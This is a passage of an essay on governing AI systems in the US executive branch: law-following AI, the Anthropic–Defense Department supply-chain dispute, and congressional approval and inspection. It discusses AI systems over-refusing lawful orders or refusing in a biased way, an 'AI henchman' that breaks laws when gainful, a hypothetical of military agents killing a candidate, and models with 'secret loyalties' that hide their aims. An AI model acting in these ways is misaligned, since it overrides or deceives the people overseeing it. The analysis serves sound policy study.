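Human staff also slow legal changes. In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) compare the civil service to ballast. An executive order may have little effect until the government's many employees change what they do, and most of them stay when a president leaves. If AI does the work, a leader could change a welfare program to favor one group over another by editing a single prompt.

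Voters who want change may not welcome a bureaucracy that slows it. In 1952 President Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a general used to giving orders, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* describes the bureaucracy as slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, and says voters agreed with Trump about this. Schneier and Sanders concede that AI could let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly. A president who wants to pay disability claims in a week instead of six months would meet the same resistance as one who wants to cut off his opponents.

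The best reply is to distinguish refusing an illegal order from obstructing a lawful one. An employee who refuses an illegal order does so openly, says which law it would break and accepts a ruling from a court or another body with authority. An employee who obstructs a lawful order delays it because she dislikes the policy. In the benefits agency, a caseworker may refuse to suspend payments without a hearing, because the statute requires one. But if the president orders staff to recheck every file and hold the hearings promptly, and she leaves the files in a drawer, she is substituting her own policy for the president's.

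Rozenshtein says that career officials sometimes deliberately delay directives, misread guidance or quietly resist. These habits restrain good presidents as well as bad ones, and nobody outside the office can easily see or correct them. A defender of divided oversight can give up this quiet resistance and keep the right to refuse orders. That would remove a safeguard, since quiet delay has probably stopped some bad orders that no employee dared to refuse openly. But the case for divided oversight would no longer depend on staff frustrating policies that voters chose.

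The line between the two is hard to draw when the law is unclear. The president's lawyers might argue that the hearing requirement does not apply to suspected fraud, and a caseworker cannot settle that question. A refusal would then be reasonable only if it were temporary and someone who can settle the question did so quickly. Even a few days' delay could be costly if the president is right and a fraud ring keeps collecting money.

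Lawful orders can also do harm when software carries them out completely. Rozenshtein argues that Congress has often written harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would concentrate on serious cases and ignore most trivial ones. A system that caught every breach could punish people far more than Congress intended without breaking any law. Suppose a statute lets the benefits agency stop payments to anyone who reports a change of address late. Caseworkers might overlook a three-day delay, but an automated system could stop payments to everyone who was three days late.

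Friction protects those recipients, though not very fairly, because their treatment depends on which official handles the file. Rozenshtein acknowledges that consistent enforcement could treat people more equally than officials do now. Congress could write the leniency into law by changing the penalty. A president could veto the change, so Congress would be safer passing it before the agency automates enforcement.

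### Unelected staff and partisan overseers

The caseworker is unelected, so Chief Justice Roberts's argument for presidential control applies fully to her, and Madison provides another. He considered whether a society could protect minorities by creating a power independent of the majority, such as a hereditary ruler, but rejected this as "a precarious security" because such a power might just as well side with the oppressors. A civil service that answered to nobody would have the same defect.

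The reply again depends on refusal being limited. A caseworker who insists on a hearing is applying a statute that elected legislators passed, and a judge can overrule her. She also cannot stop the policy alone, because the agency can give her files to someone else. The order stalls only when many employees refuse, and by then a court may have good reason to review it. None of this justifies an official hiding a lawful program from the public or deciding that the election produced the wrong result.

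Elected overseers have a different weakness. Madison expected ambitious people to defend the powers of their own offices, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that partisanship drives Congress more than any united defense of its constitutional powers. Rozenshtein notes that both parties want presidential power when they hold the presidency. Congress also needs agreement among hundreds of members before it can act, while a president can decide alone.

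In the benefits case, a committee run by the president's party might ignore an illegal suspension of payments, while one run by his opponents might block a sensible fraud check to embarrass him. The risk of obstruction is a good reason to require overseers to state a legal ground for blocking an agency's action. Partisans can still be useful, because an opposition legislator can read the files closely and correctly report that the agency skipped the hearings, even if her motives are political.

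This works only if the opposition has the power to demand the files. When one party controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, committees are likely to be weakest just when the president has the most freedom to act. Courts, inspectors and staff then matter more, because their jobs don't depend in the same way on winning the next election. Of these checks, automation most directly removes the human staff, so a government that relied on committees, courts and inspectors instead would need to make sure at least one of them still worked under one-party rule.

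### Making agencies give reasons

Divided oversight can also affect how agencies make decisions. In *The Death of Administrative Law*, Froomkin (2023) argues for understanding the executive branch as a deliberative body instead of a managerial one. In the managerial view, a president decides and subordinates carry out the decision. In Froomkin's account, Congress gives agencies discretion because they have expertise and can gather evidence. In exchange, it requires them to give reasons, which ties them to the considerations Congress chose to make relevant.

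Froomkin criticizes the Supreme Court for weakening judges' review of the reasons agencies give while inventing its own limits on what agencies may do. He thinks this moves a great deal of power from Congress to the president. He last revised the article in May 2026, a month before *Trump v. Slaughter* went further toward the managerial view, though that ruling did not strike down the procedures that require agencies to give reasons.

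In Froomkin's view, if the statute makes medical evidence relevant, the benefits agency has to consider it, regardless of what the president would probably want. This kind of deliberation also addresses part of the complaint about unelected staff, because an agency that has to explain its decisions under a statute has less room to follow its employees' preferences.

However, a language model could easily write three careful pages for each of two million recipients, and an overseer could not tell from the text alone whether the evidence had affected the outcome. The agency could have chosen the result first and generated the explanation later. Human officials do this too, but testers can check a model by running the same file many times, first with different medical records and then with different statements of the president's views. If only the president's views change the result, the medical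 reasons in the letter did not decide the case.

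## Binding government AI to the law instead of to an official

A caseworker at a benefits agency can refuse to stop a payment when the statute requires a hearing first. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes preserving this safeguard when software takes over her job, using AI systems that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to act illegally for them. A president could still use such a system to change the agency's priorities or tighten its fraud checks, but not to skip the required hearings.

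They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which treats the law only as a source of risk to its boss. A henchman would obey most laws most of the time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't search the car. It would break the law whenever its boss stood to gain more than he risked. An agency can therefore learn little from a clean record about which kind of system it has bought, because the two behave differently only in those cases.

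### Duties without rights

The law currently imposes duties on people and the organizations they run. O'Keefe and his co-authors want it to treat AI agents as "legal actors", meaning that the law would attribute an agent's actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it without giving it rights. They compare this to a knife that could detect that it was about to be used in a murder and retract its blade. If such a knife existed, the law could reasonably require it to retract. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical review of the idea, Hernandez Delgado looks to Spanish law for an existing parallel.

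Officials could not escape blame by pointing at the software, because developers and users would have their own duty to make sure their agents follow the law. Many laws depend on what a person knew or intended, and whether software can know or intend anything is disputed. The article suggests inferring these states from evidence such as the instructions an agent received and the reasoning it wrote down, but warns that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. The problem is smaller in the benefits case, because the hearing requirement applies regardless of intent.

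Deciding which laws should bind the system is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law on compensating people for harm). They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law, and they might let an agent take some legal risks. A hearing requirement in a benefits statute may fall outside those core areas, so a system bound only to them might stop the payments without a hearing. To protect recipients, a legislature would have to add the benefits statute to the laws that bind the system.

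The authors think the case for their proposal is strongest in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing her reelection race secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have had a duty to disobey that order. The president might escape prosecution under a disputed reading of the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States*. If she expects immunity and no soldier is involved, the agents' refusal may be the only thing that could prevent the killing.

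The article therefore favors checks before deployment as well as penalties afterwards. Anyone who wanted to use an AI agent in a high-stakes government role would first have to show that it follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that the agent must do so even when someone instructs it not to. Experiments can test how well current models resist such instructions.

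Earlier scholars doubted that any of this was possible because they assumed programmers would have to translate each statute into code. Language models can read statutes as written. The article's evidence of their legal skill comes partly from GPT-4, which applied legal rules correctly 82 percent of the time on one benchmark. On the same benchmark, language models recalled the right rule only 59 percent of the time. Those scores are too old to be a good guide to current systems, but a model that reasons well can still start from the wrong rule. Many design questions remain open. More than forty scholars discussed them over three days in August 2025, and the resulting *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim they agreed.

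### A disputed order, step by step

Suppose that the benefits agency runs on a law-following system when the president orders the suspensions, and that the statute plainly requires hearings first. The system might handle the order like this:

1. *Identify the governing law.* It retrieves the benefits statute, the agency's regulations and any court orders in force, and finds the hearing requirement.
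2. *Judge legality.* It checks whether the people on the list have had hearings and whether any exception covers them. They have not, and none does.
3. *Seek clarification.* It asks the agency's lawyers whether the president wants the payments to stop at once or wants the hearings to begin. People write orders loosely, and he may have meant something lawful.
4. *Refuse or proceed.* If the answer is "at once", it leaves the payments running and offers to send out hearing notices that afternoon. It keeps deciding new claims.
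5. *Record the reason.* It logs the order, the name of the person who gave it, the relevant words of the statute and the lawyers' answer. The inspector general gets a copy as well as the agency head.

Now suppose the statute allows suspension without a hearing "to prevent imminent loss from fraud". The president's lawyers think an unexplained mismatch is enough. The committee's lawyers think the agency needs some evidence that the recipient lied. Both readings are reasonable, and more legal research won't settle the matter.

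If the designers allow refusal only for clear violations, the system carries out the order once the agency's lawyers have put their interpretation of the law in writing. It could still do so in a way that is easier to undo, such as giving recipients a week's notice so they can go to court. That week costs money if the president is right about the fraud, but skipping it hurts honest recipients if he is wrong. Someone has to decide in advance which mistake is worse, and Congress has a better claim to do so than an engineer.

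In a third version, a judge has ordered the agency to resume the payments, and the president tells the system to ignore the order, saying the judge has misread the statute. The system should follow the order while it remains in force. The president can appeal or ask a higher court to suspend it. This case is easier for the system than the ambiguous statute because it doesn't have to decide who is right about fraud. It only has to check that the order is genuine, that no higher court has suspended it, and whom it covers. Those checks still require care, because the order may protect only the recipients who sued, and two courts may reach different results about the same conduct.

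In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would provide infrastructure for some of these steps. An independent registry would tie every AI agent to an identified legal person, such as a company. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check its actions against those terms and the law in force at that moment. The system would keep records and allow an agent's authority to be revoked.

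This would help most with finding the current law and showing who was responsible, but a registry entry can't settle what "imminent loss from fraud" means. The proposal is also a blueprint without test results, and the paper lists empirical validation, a formal threat model and the governance of the registry among its open questions. The registry's governance matters a great deal for government, because a president who controlled the registry might be able to switch off an inspector's AI tools by revoking the tools' authority.

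### Who decides what the law means?

If the system refuses orders to break the law, a president can still try to change what it treats as law. The attorney general might write a memo concluding that the hearing requirement does not apply to suspected fraud, even though the statute contains no such exception. If the system treats the memo as binding, it will stop the payments and log a legal reason. Government lawyers wrote memos justifying what an administration wanted long before AI, but staff could read them and refuse to go along, whereas an administration could load this memo into every agency's systems overnight.

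Making court orders the final authority would partly solve the problem. The system would treat the attorney general's memo as an argument, compare it with the statute and defer to a judge's ruling. It would refuse an order that rests on a memo contradicting the statute's plain text, and the president could not use a new memo to escape a court order. But judges rule only after somebody sues. Until then, the executive's lawyers would prevail on most close questions, and in a secret program they might never face a judge. Publishing the legal opinions that a system relies on would help, because recipients could challenge an interpretation before many of them lost their payments.

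The arrangement gives judges more power too. A system that always obeys courts would also obey a supreme court that was seizing power, as in Forethought's example. Designers could let the system reject baseless court orders, but the president's lawyers would then call every unwelcome order baseless. It seems better to accept some risk from judges, who can act only on cases that others bring, than to have software decide when a court has exceeded its authority. Congress could reduce the risk by specifying which kinds of court orders the system must carry out automatically.

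### Legal abuses and illegitimate refusals

Some harmful orders are legal. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), O'Keefe, the original proposal's lead author, concedes that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. A law-following system can still exploit these gaps. His example is a system that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies, finds thousands of unnoticed crimes and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it against opponents and not allies, and defendants would struggle to prove that prosecutors had singled them out.

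The benefits agency could similarly offer hearings by telephone at two days' notice, starting with districts that voted against the president. Choosing those districts for that reason might well be illegal, but the order need not mention the reason. A system that checked only the text of the order would find a list of places and a schedule.

O'Keefe responds that government AI also needs something like good character. No statute can define it, but people can assess it in a particular system, as senators assess a nominee. He therefore wants Congress to approve certain sensitive systems before agencies use them. Character helps with gray areas, but it also gives the software more room for judgment, which makes another worry worse.

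Training might bias a model against some policies. If the model is allowed to refuse illegal orders, it could find legal problems more readily in orders that advance those policies. There are so many statutes that it would seldom lack one to cite. The agency would drift toward the model's biases, even though each refusal would appear to follow the law.

Even an unbiased system could refuse too much. Suppose officials give it 1,000 significant orders a year, ten of them illegal, and it judges 98 percent of both the legal and the illegal ones correctly. It would stop nearly all the illegal orders, but it would also block about twenty lawful ones, so about two out of three refusals would be wrong. If it refused only clear violations, it might stop seven of the illegal orders and block one lawful order. Courts and inspectors would have to catch the other three illegal orders. That is a drawback,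 but officials are unlikely to tolerate a system whose refusals are usually mistaken, and its mistakes would give them a good excuse to remove the safeguard.

Designers can also hold the system to the same standard as a caseworker who refuses an order openly and accepts a ruling on it. The system should not lock officials out, alter records or work against the policy elsewhere. Testers can look for bias by submitting the same order under presidents of different parties, or by replacing a policy the model seems to favor with one it doesn't while keeping the legal question the same.

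The ruling has to come quickly, and it matters who gives it. If the president appoints the reviewer and can fire them, the president may get to decide what counts as illegal. A judge would be harder for the president to control, but slower. A reasonable compromise might be to give a judge a short deadline and have the system do whatever is easier to reverse until the judge rules. For the suspensions, that usually means continuing to pay.

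### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In these examples, a legislature writes the limits. In a real dispute that began in 2025, the company Anthropic wrote them. US defense and intelligence agencies have used its Claude AI models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

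On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. This applies the accountability argument for unified control to a supplier, since voters can replace a president but not the head of a software company.

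According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, department spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a military customer faces operational uncertainty when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, if it was what Anthropic offered.

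Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two main reasons for the company's restrictions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

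The reliability argument is about a product, and the company that makes it may know of failures that the buyer doesn't. The surveillance argument is about a gap in the law. It may be correct, and it closely resembles O'Keefe's point about loopholes, but a company has no special authority to decide how the country should fill that gap.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3 under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26 while its case continued. The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the other designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported.

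Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, but she found that the government had instead punished the company for its criticism. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the department had installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin also wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and she did not give Anthropic a right to military business.

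The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department on September 25. The statute in that case is broader and covers "any person" able to deny or disrupt the operation of covered technology, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The same article reports that the record described Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorized and necessary. The company's motives did not matter because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling covers work for the Defense Department and does not bar Anthropic from working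 with the rest of the government.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former national security officials. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported the officials' argument that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on November 18. The request was still pending two days later, and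 Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

"All lawful uses" is a promise about the customer's conduct. It does not require the software to refuse unlawful uses, as law-following AI would, and the department makes the initial decision about whether a use is lawful. Anthropic's two restrictions would rule out some uses even if those uses were legal.

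The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still cause trouble for law-following AI. If a vendor trains a model to refuse clearly illegal orders, the model might refuse an order that the department considers legal. It would then fail to perform a function that the department considers authorized, which is close to what Katsas described. News accounts of the ruling do not suggest that the judges considered this case, and the judges might decide that their reasoning does not apply to it. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring government AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, since the refusal would then be part of what the government had ordered.

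A statute would also apply to every supplier. At a meeting three days before the ban, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If he was right, the company's restrictions would protect Americans from AI surveillance only until the department replaced Anthropic's model with another vendor's.

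## One chain of command with separate approval, inspection and supply

The Defense Department wanted to direct its AI without asking a supplier's permission, and Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses in advance. A government could partly satisfy both by dividing powers over the system among different people. The president, acting through the agency head, alone would give it daily instructions. Other bodies would decide which systems the agency may use, read the records and stop a system that goes wrong, but they could not tell it whom to pay. Several authors have proposed parts of this arrangement, which together divide the work roughly as follows.

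| Power | Who would hold it | What the holder could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | The president, through the agency head | Use the system for purposes outside its approval |
| Approve | Congress, by statute, for sensitive uses; the agency for the rest | Give the system daily orders |
| Modify | The agency, for repairs and security fixes; Congress, for any new use | Add a new use and call it maintenance |
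| Inspect | An inspector general with technical staff; a research office that works for Congress | Change the system or its instructions |
| Suspend | The agency head at any time; a judge, once someone sues | In the judge's case, write a new policy for the system |
| Supply | At least two companies whose models have separate origins | Alter the system or switch it off after delivery |

The benefits system would then never receive contradictory orders, because the committee that objects to the suspensions could not overrule the president. But if Congress had approved the system on the condition that it never stops a payment without a hearing, the president could not lawfully use it to stop two million payments without hearings.

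Suspending a benefits system is difficult because switching it off would stop every payment. A judge would need to cancel Monday's instructions and restore Sunday's while payments continued, so the agency would have to keep earlier versions of the system in working order.

In the United States, a congressional committee could not hold the power to approve. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. But Congress can ban something in advance and then make exceptions by statute.

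### Congress approves one system at a time

O'Keefe favors this arrangement. He starts from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Senators examine department heads and leave most of the staff alone, since confirming everyone would take up nearly all their time. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, he argues, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

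Congress would first pass a law that lists "Protected Use Cases" and bans AI from them by default. His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and military deployments inside the country. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. Many agencies would be exempt, possibly including the benefits agency, though probably not its criminal fraud investigators.

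The same law would let agencies use narrow AI systems from the start, which O'Keefe thinks are unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilizing. It would also let agencies start developing and testing more capable systems, with a generous budget so that companies would build prototypes even though Congress might later reject them.

Suppose the Justice Department wants to use O'Keefe's crime-finding system to select people for criminal investigation. The system would search purchased data, internet material, intelligence, footage from public security cameras and government files such as mortgage applications, and it would obtain warrants for more information. A search of mortgage applications alone would probably turn up many false statements, and somebody would have to choose which to pursue.

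The department could build a prototype and try it on closed cases. The law would have to define testing carefully, because a "test" on living suspects that produced real leads would in effect be a deployment. O'Keefe considers this drafting problem manageable. For example, the law could bar investigators from opening a case based on a test result.

During testing, officials would brief the relevant committees and ask which further tests they wanted. The department would then send Congress a request describing the models and safeguards, reporting the test results, and specifying who may operate the system, for what purposes and under whose supervision. The request would also list the later changes the department wanted permission to make.

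Legislators would then negotiate the terms. They might remove the camera footage, require the department to tell judges how the system picked each suspect, and demand a monthly count of suspects by district. If they agreed, Congress would pass an ordinary statute authorizing this one deployment. The ban would still cover every other system, so the department could not cite its approved fraud detector to justify a new system that monitors protesters.

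The statute would also list permitted changes. O'Keefe would let agencies keep the system running, improve its interface and strengthen its security, but not adapt it for riskier uses. Congress could begin with a small deployment and expand it as confidence grew. His list does not settle what happens when a supplier replaces the underlying model. A new model may treat the same file differently, but requiring Congress to vote on every upgrade would leave the department with outdated software. The statute could allow an upgrade if the new model passes the original tests and an inspector confirms the results.

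Approval could expire on a fixed date, or lapse if the department ignored a required safeguard. If approval were permanent, Congress could withdraw it only by passing another law, which the president could veto. With an expiry date, a president who wanted to keep the system would have to persuade Congress to renew the approval.

Federal employees who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who willfully helped them. O'Keefe compares this with the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits employees from spending more than Congress has appropriated. The obvious weakness is that the Justice Department, which runs the system in this example, would decide whether to prosecute. A supplier would probably take the penalties more seriously than an employee would, since it would still be in business under the next administration.

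Approval would mainly reduce the danger that an administration builds a powerful system for choosing suspects before anyone outside the executive branch has examined it. Officials could still use the approved system unfairly. Suppose it flags two percent of files for investigation, whichever side they concern. If officials give it 5,000 files on their opponents' donors and 500 on their own donors, it will flag 100 of their opponents' donors and ten of their own. Testing the system would not reveal this imbalance, so inspectors would also need to know which files officials gave it.

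### Gridlock, vetoes and emergencies

O'Keefe admits that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that its dysfunction could weaken the government's ability to act. But he argues that without more aggressive congressional oversight, the AI transformation of the executive branch would almost certainly be disastrous. He adds that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. These points explain why a functioning Congress would be useful, but not how to fix its dysfunction.

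A better answer depends on what happens when Congress does nothing. Under O'Keefe's ban, human investigators carry on as before, and delay means missing crimes that a machine would have found. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that takes the opposite approach for private companies. It would require the government to review powerful models before release, but would let companies go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This prevents officials from blocking a company through inaction, but the same rule for government systems would let a president's allies in Congress approve a deployment by not meeting.

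The ban is probably the better default for criminal investigations, because a wrongly chosen suspect can suffer serious harm and people can already do the job. It would be a worse fit for software that defends a power grid, because waiting six months for a vote might leave a known weakness open. Congress could leave such software off the list of protected uses.

A president would have little reason to veto an approval he had requested, unless Congress had attached conditions he disliked. Getting him to sign the original ban would be harder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections left Democrats with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 31 Republicans in the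 House and 11 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes some openings for bipartisan AI laws but says their scope and timing are uncertain under divided government.

Congress could attach the ban to a bill the president wants. In November 2026, lawmakers of both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the year-end defense bill. But legislators also protect their committees' authority. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over some of the subjects their committees handle. A system that chooses suspects could involve the judiciary, intelligence and appropriations committees, and each might want its own hearings.

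When one party controls both branches, the danger is automatic approval rather than delay. A loyal majority could authorize the president's system in a week with hardly any conditions. If the authorization expired shortly after the next election, new members would at least have a chance to reconsider it.

Notice to Congress is faster than approval. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) suggests a notice requirement based on the law that governs secret operations abroad. For each high-risk national security system, the president would sign a determination that the tool is necessary and lawful and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The president would have to notify certain congressional committees shortly afterwards and keep them informed of major failures. This makes the president personally responsible, which fits the case for unified control. The committees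 could not stop the system unless Congress passed a law.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would do something similar for the Defense Department. A senior official would approve each high-risk military use of AI, and the department would notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying a category of such uses. In "extraordinary circumstances" it could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. The bill would bar the department from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to launch them. It would also bar the department from using AI to single out Americans in the United States for investigation without express legal authority, with exceptions such as specific threats to its personnel. Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, 2026, and the Senate sent it to committee.

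Any of these laws would probably need an emergency exception, and a president could abuse it. Rozenshtein describes a hypothetical cyberattack that ends within 48 hours, while the surveillance it prompted stays in place for the next crisis. He counts more than 40 national emergencies still in effect and suggests that declarations should end after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. Emergency approvals for AI could expire the same way. Congress could also bar prosecutors from using the system's findings in cases unrelated to the emergency, so that a president would gain less by inventing an emergency.

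An administration can evade even a firm deadline by arguing that the law doesn't cover what it is doing. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to withdraw troops from hostilities after 60 or 90 days unless Congress authorizes them to stay. In 2011 the Obama administration continued operations in Libya past the 60-day mark by arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". A future administration could similarly argue that its software is only being tested, or is too narrow to need approval. A court might disagree, but only if someone who could sue found out about the software.

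### A research office that works for Congress

Congress would need experts to judge a detailed request, so O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO. It would resemble the Office of Technology Assessment, a defunct agency that advised Congress on new technology. CAIRO would employ permanent technical staff, some with security clearances, and have secure computers on which members of Congress could try out classified prototypes. It would run some tests itself but rely heavily on tests by outsiders and the executive branch, so its staff would need to recognize badly designed tests.

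The office would have separate majority and minority staffs, plus some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have significant protections. When one party controls the presidency and both houses, the minority staff might be the only people in Congress with both a motive to look for abuses and the skill to find them. Their protections should include access to the same models and records as the majority staff, because extra money would do little to help them find abuses without that access.

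Dividing experts between the majority and minority could lead the two sides to draw opposite conclusions from the same test, leaving members to believe whichever they preferred. Shared staff could reduce this risk by publishing an agreed account of what the test measured before either side interpreted it. CAIRO would also have to compete with AI companies for a small number of specialists. O'Keefe doubts that more resources would be enough to get Congress to act, though he thinks they could be a first step.

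A bill from Representative Tom Barrett would put a new AI oversight office in the White House instead. The office's head would sit in the Cabinet and testify regularly before Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Barrett Introduces Bill to Create Federal AI Oversight Office*. This might help a president coordinate agencies, but the head would be the president's own adviser. O'Keefe wants Congress to have a body that it alone controls, and he is surely right when the purpose is to check the president's AI systems.

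### Inspection after approval

Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and clearance to see classified systems. The inspector could test a copy of the suspect-selection system by changing only the party or political donations in each file. The inspector could also expose the skewed selection of donors by checking which files officials submitted.

The inspector would need to know that the copy matches the system in use. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code computed from its internal numbers, right after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters those numbers. It would not change if officials changed the written instructions they give the model, so the agency would have to log the instructions separately, with copies held somewhere the agency could not edit them.

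Inspection of this kind barely slows an agency down, but it exposes sensitive systems to more people, any of whom might leak information or make a mistake. Rozenshtein warns that agencies can capture the inspectors who oversee them and that classification can hide systems. A president may also be able to dismiss an inspector whose findings are unwelcome.

Software could report continuously instead of relying on inspectors' occasional visits. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send designated committees real-time updates, comply automatically with congressional subpoenas or alert Congress to wrongdoing by itself. They leave these questions open, and no test in an agency has yet shown that such a system works.

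Routine counts would be easier to trust than alerts about suspected wrongdoing, which require judgment. The benefits system could send a committee a nightly report of how many payments it had stopped and whether anyone had changed its instructions. On the Tuesday of the suspensions, the number of stopped payments would jump from a few hundred to two million, and the committee would see this without waiting for recipients to complain. If the system also sent alerts about suspected wrongdoing, and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the million decisions it made each year, staff would receive a thousand false alarms a year and might soon stop reading them.

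Automatic reports from the criminal investigation system would carry a different risk, because committee members could learn that a political rival was under investigation and leak it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether another AI system could audit the first without revealing sensitive information. Such an auditor might report, without naming anyone, that a disproportionate number of suspects were donors to one party. But an administration that controlled the auditor's instructions could tell it to reassure Congress regardless of its findings.

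Presidents sometimes have valid legal grounds to withhold subpoenaed documents, and a system that handed everything over at once would deprive them of the chance to object. The system could instead send the documents to a court, which would hold them until a judge ruled. This would be slower, but it would prevent anyone from deleting the documents during the dispute.

Automatic compliance with court orders would shorten the time between a judge's decision and the next payment. A law-following system would comply as part of its ordinary work, but a simpler system could have a separate channel through which a court can freeze an instruction. The channel would have to be secure, since a criminal with a forged order could otherwise halt a fraud investigation. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how courts can keep temporary relief effective when AI acts faster than judges can. One answer is to require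 the week's notice from the benefits case before every action that is hard to undo, though this would cause some delay.

Congress and the courts could also use AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest it might help legislators negotiate and draft a bill quickly after an abuse comes to light, and that courts in particular may need better tools to keep up with the executive. Rozenshtein also suggests technical training for judges and access to court-appointed AI experts. For example, a judge with a good AI tool could compare 10,000 suspension letters in an afternoon and find that they all gave the same reason.

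These tools would reduce the executive's advantage in speed and expertise without taking any power away from it. But Rozenshtein points out that members of Congress who understand a system perfectly may still lack the political will to challenge a president of their own party. Courts and Congress would also need suppliers that the president cannot easily pressure. If their tools came from the same company as the agency's, one hidden flaw could mislead both the agency and its overseers.

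### Several suppliers, separately built

The worst such flaw would be deliberate. Forethought says an AI system has a "secret loyalty" if it appears to serve its institution while covertly advancing someone else's interests, such as those of an executive at the company that built it. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought therefore wants militaries to buy autonomous systems from several providers, so that no single provider could stage a coup by subverting the systems it supplied.

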